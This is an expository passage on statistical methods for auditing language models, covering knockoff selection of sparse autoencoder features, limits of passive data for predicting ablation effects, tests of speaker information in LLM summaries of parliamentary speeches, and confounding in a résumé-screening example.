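Activations are hard to test directly, because a single number in them often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than a layer has numbers, so each concept corresponds to a direction across many of the numbers. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate these directions. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from z. Training minimises

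‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries of z),

where the second term pushes most entries to zero and λ sets how hard it pushes. Each entry of z is a feature. Ideally, a feature is active only when the text contains one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or grammatical structure.

Among tens of thousands of features, many will match any given concept by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses a four-step procedure with knockoffs to limit such false findings in the small language model Pythia-70M.

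1. Run the model on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, which people had labelled positive or negative, and record 32,768 autoencoder features at one layer.
2. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation.
3. Draw knockoffs of these features from a normal distribution with matching means and covariances.
4. Fit a lasso that predicts the label from the features and their knockoffs, and apply the knockoff+ threshold with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

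This selected 129 of the 512 features. The paper concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise, but a feature can also miss the threshold because the test lacked power. The statistic W was positive for 332 features and negative for at most 180. For features without information, W should be positive and negative equally often, so the surplus of 152 suggests that at least about 150 features carry information, more than the 129 selected. The paper also calls the features with the most negative values of W misleading, although a feature with no information has a negative W half of the time.

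The response variable in this test was the label that people had given each sentence. The test did not use Pythia-70M's output. The selected features therefore carry information about sentiment, but the model may not use them. An auditor checking cited reasons would have to replace the labels with the model's own verdicts. Even then, a feature might be selected only because it correlates with one of the 32,256 features that step 2 left out.

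The 10% guarantee also assumes that the features are normally distributed, which is clearly false for sparse features. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. Its real column is mostly zeros, while a normally distributed knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so the two columns are not exchangeable. The bound by Barber, Candès and Samworth for inaccurate knockoffs is useless if a real feature can never be negative, because swapping the columns would give the feature negative values. The actual error rate may still be near 10%, since a lasso mostly responds to correlations, and the knockoffs do reproduce those. Simulating labels that don't depend on some of the features would show whether it is.

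### Predicting the effect of removing a feature

Researchers often use the features they find to change a model's behaviour, for example by setting a feature to zero (ablation) or strengthening it (steering). Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that passive data are not, in general, enough to determine what such a change will do.

The argument is easiest to follow with two prompts. Suppose an auditor records a model's activations on both, along with its score for the correct answer. The activations are two points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Pick a direction at right angles to the line between the points, and imagine a second model whose score is the first model's score plus t times the distance moved from that line in that direction. The two models give the same scores on both prompts, because the prompts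 do not differ in that direction. But if the auditor pushes the activations one unit that way, the second model's score changes by t more than the first's, and t can be any number, positive or negative. Any statistic computed from the records, including a knockoff selection, is the same for both models, so it cannot determine the size or even the sign of the push's effect.

The differences between the activations for n prompts span at most n − 1 dimensions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, while the activations had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at each position in the text. For a typical feature, more than 99.9% of the change made by steering lay outside the directions in which the observed prompts varied. The argument would not apply to data that varied in every direction. It also does not apply to an auditor who has the model's weights and can compute the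 gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each activation.

Association can mislead even in directions that the data cover. Suppose two activations are always equal, and later layers use only the second. A regression of the output on the first predicts that raising the first by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising the first alone doesn't change the output. A conditional test avoids this mistake if it holds the second activation fixed, but not if the second is missing from the list of variables.

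Guo and colleagues measured the errors of such predictions in four models, on tasks such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They removed one feature at a time and compared the change in the correct answer's log-probability with two predictions. The first was the gradient multiplied by the change in activations. The second came from a linear probe, a regression of the log-probability on the strength of the feature's direction in the activations at the end of the prompt. The table gives average errors in standard deviations of the log-probability.

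| Model | Gradient: correct sign | Probe: correct sign | Gradient: average error | Probe: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probes did worse than chance on the sign mainly because they predict no change when a feature is inactive at the end of the prompt, and the researchers counted that as a wrong sign. In a steering experiment, which gives a fairer comparison, the probe's coefficient and the gradient's estimate both differed significantly from zero in 141 cases, and their signs disagreed in 27 of these (19%). The probes' errors in size were much larger. For the features with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the actual response to a small amount of steering.

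Passive data can still help find candidate features. The researchers chose sets of up to ten features by several rules, then removed each set on prompts they had not used for the gradient or correlation selections. The sets chosen by gradients changed the answers more than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task, but their advantage over sets chosen by a method that allows for dependence between features was not significant. Gradients also describe only small changes. When the researchers steered by five times a feature's largest normal activation, the gradient's prediction was badly wrong for most of the features selected by the method that allows for dependence.

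### Summaries of parliamentary speeches

With generated text, the auditor can at least test the model's own output. Simnacher and colleagues had two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, summarise German parliamentary speeches from 1949 to 2022. They tested whether a summary contains information about the speaker's party or gender beyond what is in the speech, using about 54,000 speeches for party and 51,000 for gender. For every summary, the model received the speech and the same instructions.

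If a model's training data had nothing to do with these speeches and speakers, the null hypothesis would be true automatically, because the summary would depend only on the speech and on random sampling choices unrelated to the speaker. This holds even for a model that is biased in the ordinary sense. Suppose it guesses a speaker's party from the wording and summarises members of that party more harshly. The guess depends only on the speech, so the summary contains no information about the speaker beyond what the speech already provides, and the test should not detect the bias.

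The null hypothesis can be false if the model has memorised something about the speakers. Simnacher and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts by averaging the outcomes of the k most similar training cases. On new cases, its predictions contain no information about the true outcome beyond what the inputs provide. On its own training cases, each average includes the case's own outcome, which makes up half of the average when k is 2 and a tenth when k is 10. The test detected this dependence on the outcome more often when k was smaller.

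All 16 tests on the real summaries rejected the null hypothesis. The table gives the test statistics, which should be roughly standard normal under the null hypothesis, so values above 1.64 are significant. The learned embeddings came from classifiers the researchers had trained on other speeches and summaries to predict the speaker's party or gender.

| Embeddings of speech | Embeddings of summary | Gemma: gender | Gemma: party | Qwen: gender | Qwen: party |
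|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four general ones | Four general ones | 24.7 | 34.7 | 34.1 | 51.3 |
| General and learned | General and learned | 4.2 | 11.9 | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| General and learned | Learned | 3.5 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| Learned | Learned | 4.6 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 20.0 |

The sharp drop after the first row shows that the general embeddings had lost information in the speeches about the speaker. At least part of the dependence in that row was therefore an artefact of the embeddings. The remaining rows could contain a smaller artefact of the same kind. In the researchers' simulations, embeddings that had lost information raised the false-alarm rate to as much as 86% with 10,000 speeches, and the real tests used about five times as many speeches.

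The researchers also measured power in the simulations by making a yes-or-no attribute depend on the summary as well as the speech. With 1,000 speeches, a test that used only the right embeddings detected this dependence every time. When they added other embeddings, as an auditor who doesn't know the right ones would have to, the detection rate was at most about 10%. With 5,000 speeches, it rose to between 55% and 97% as long as the right embeddings were included.

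Simnacher and colleagues suspect memorisation, because both summarisers probably saw parliamentary transcripts in training. They consider lost information a less likely explanation for the later rows but can't rule it out. The statistics could also have been inflated because the embedding models may have seen the transcripts too, and because the speeches are not independent. About 4,000 speakers gave the roughly 275,000 speeches in the full collection.

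The dependence would be real if it came from memorisation, but spurious if it came from information lost in the embeddings. An auditor could help to distinguish these explanations by repeating the test on speeches that new members of parliament gave after the models' training ended. The summarisers could not have memorised those speeches, so a rejection would suggest that the embeddings had lost information. But even memorisation would not show that a model used the speaker's party. The model might repeat a phrase from a news report about the speech, and that phrase might reveal the party to a reader.

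### Ratings of a model's answers

The parliament study was difficult partly because it had to hold a whole speech fixed. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* deals with an easier case, in which the tested feature is a text but the variables to hold fixed are a few numbers, such as the length of an answer. An auditor can then test whether the content of an answer helps to predict its rating once its length is known.

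1. Split the data in half, and use one half to train a model that predicts the rating from length and similar characteristics.
2. For each answer in the other half, subtract the predicted rating from the real one. The result r is the part of the rating that length does not explain.
3. Connect each answer to the few others with the most similar embeddings.
4. Multiply the values of r for each connected pair, and compute

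T = Σ rᵢrⱼ / √(Σ rᵢ²rⱼ²),

where both sums run over the connected pairs.

If content doesn't matter beyond length, positive and negative products tend to cancel and T is roughly standard normal. If it does matter, answers with similar content tend to be rated too high together or too low together, so most products are positive. A second version of the test also swaps the roles of the two halves and combines the results, which raises power.

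The auditor has to model only the rating given length, not the text. This matters because several existing tests become unreliable when they try to learn from an embedding. The researchers kept the real texts and characteristics from two collections of model answers but simulated ratings that did not depend on content. Some existing tests then rejected the true null hypothesis in up to 81% of runs, against a target of 5%, while the new test did so in 4.8% to 6.0%. In other simulations with invented data, one existing test rejected a true null hypothesis in 95.6% of runs, while the new test never exceeded 7.8%. The projected covariance measure, which Simnacher and colleagues used, did not fail this badly, with a false-alarm rate between 3.8% and 9.0% in four simulated settings.

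The researchers then applied the two-way version to three kinds of real feedback. Since the result depends on how the data are split, they repeated each test 200 times and reported twice the median p-value.

| Feedback | Held fixed | New test | Projected covariance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's quality ratings of 3,400 answers | Length of prompt and answer, number of ratings | 0.002 | 0.077 |
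| Whether people found an error in 1,000 solutions to maths problems | Length, subject, difficulty and others | 0.068 | 0.291 |
| A language model's preferences between 3,000 pairs of answers | Lengths, and which models wrote the answers | 0.0008 | 0.209 |

Whether people find an error in a maths solution depends on what the solution contains, so the null hypothesis in the second row is almost certainly false, yet neither test rejected it at 0.05. This may be because a general-purpose embedding represents a solution's topic much better than its correctness. The new test can also miss an influence that changes direction. If a formal tone raises the ratings of long answers and lowers those of short ones, neighbouring answers can have values of r with opposite signs, and the products cancel.

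The third test is the closest to an audit of a model's reasons, because its response variable is the judgement of a language model, Mistral 7B. It shows that something in the answers besides their length and authorship predicts which one the judge prefers. That could be accuracy, tone, layout or topic, since the embedding mixes them all. If the judge cited accuracy, an auditor would have to test a measure of accuracy while holding everything else in the text fixed. Those other variables would be as complex as the text itself, so the test would lose its main advantage.

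### Why a dependence in passive data does not show use

Suppose an auditor has a screening model's answers to 400 real résumés and has coded each résumé for five attributes. The model sometimes cites volunteer work as a reason. Among applicants alike on the other four attributes, 200 mention volunteer work and 200 do not. The model approves 120 of the first group and 80 of the second. A valid conditional test would give a p-value below 0.0001.

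But suppose the model ignores volunteer work and responds to how fluently the résumé reads, which the auditor did not code. It says yes to 80% of fluent résumés and 20% of the others. If two thirds of the résumés that mention volunteer work are fluent, the share of yeses among them is

⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60%.

If only one third of the other résumés are fluent, their share is 40%. This produces exactly the pattern that the auditor found, although deleting the line about volunteer work would not change any answer. Collecting more résumés would only make the p-value smaller. The test correctly shows that volunteer work predicts the answer given the other coded attributes, but this does not establish that the model used it.

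The missing attribute causes the problem, not the lack of an experiment. Observational data alone could show that a model used a field in a five-field form, but a free-text résumé has no complete list of fields to hold fixed.

For activations, a complete record isn't enough either if the response is a label that people supplied, because a feature can help predict whether people call a review positive even if every later layer of the model ignores it. To test whether the model uses the feature, an auditor can remove it and see whether the model's own verdict changes. For the résumés, the auditor can include the line about volunteer work at random and run the model again. Apart from chance differences, fluent résumés would then be equally common with and without the line, and the gap of 20 percentage points would disappear.
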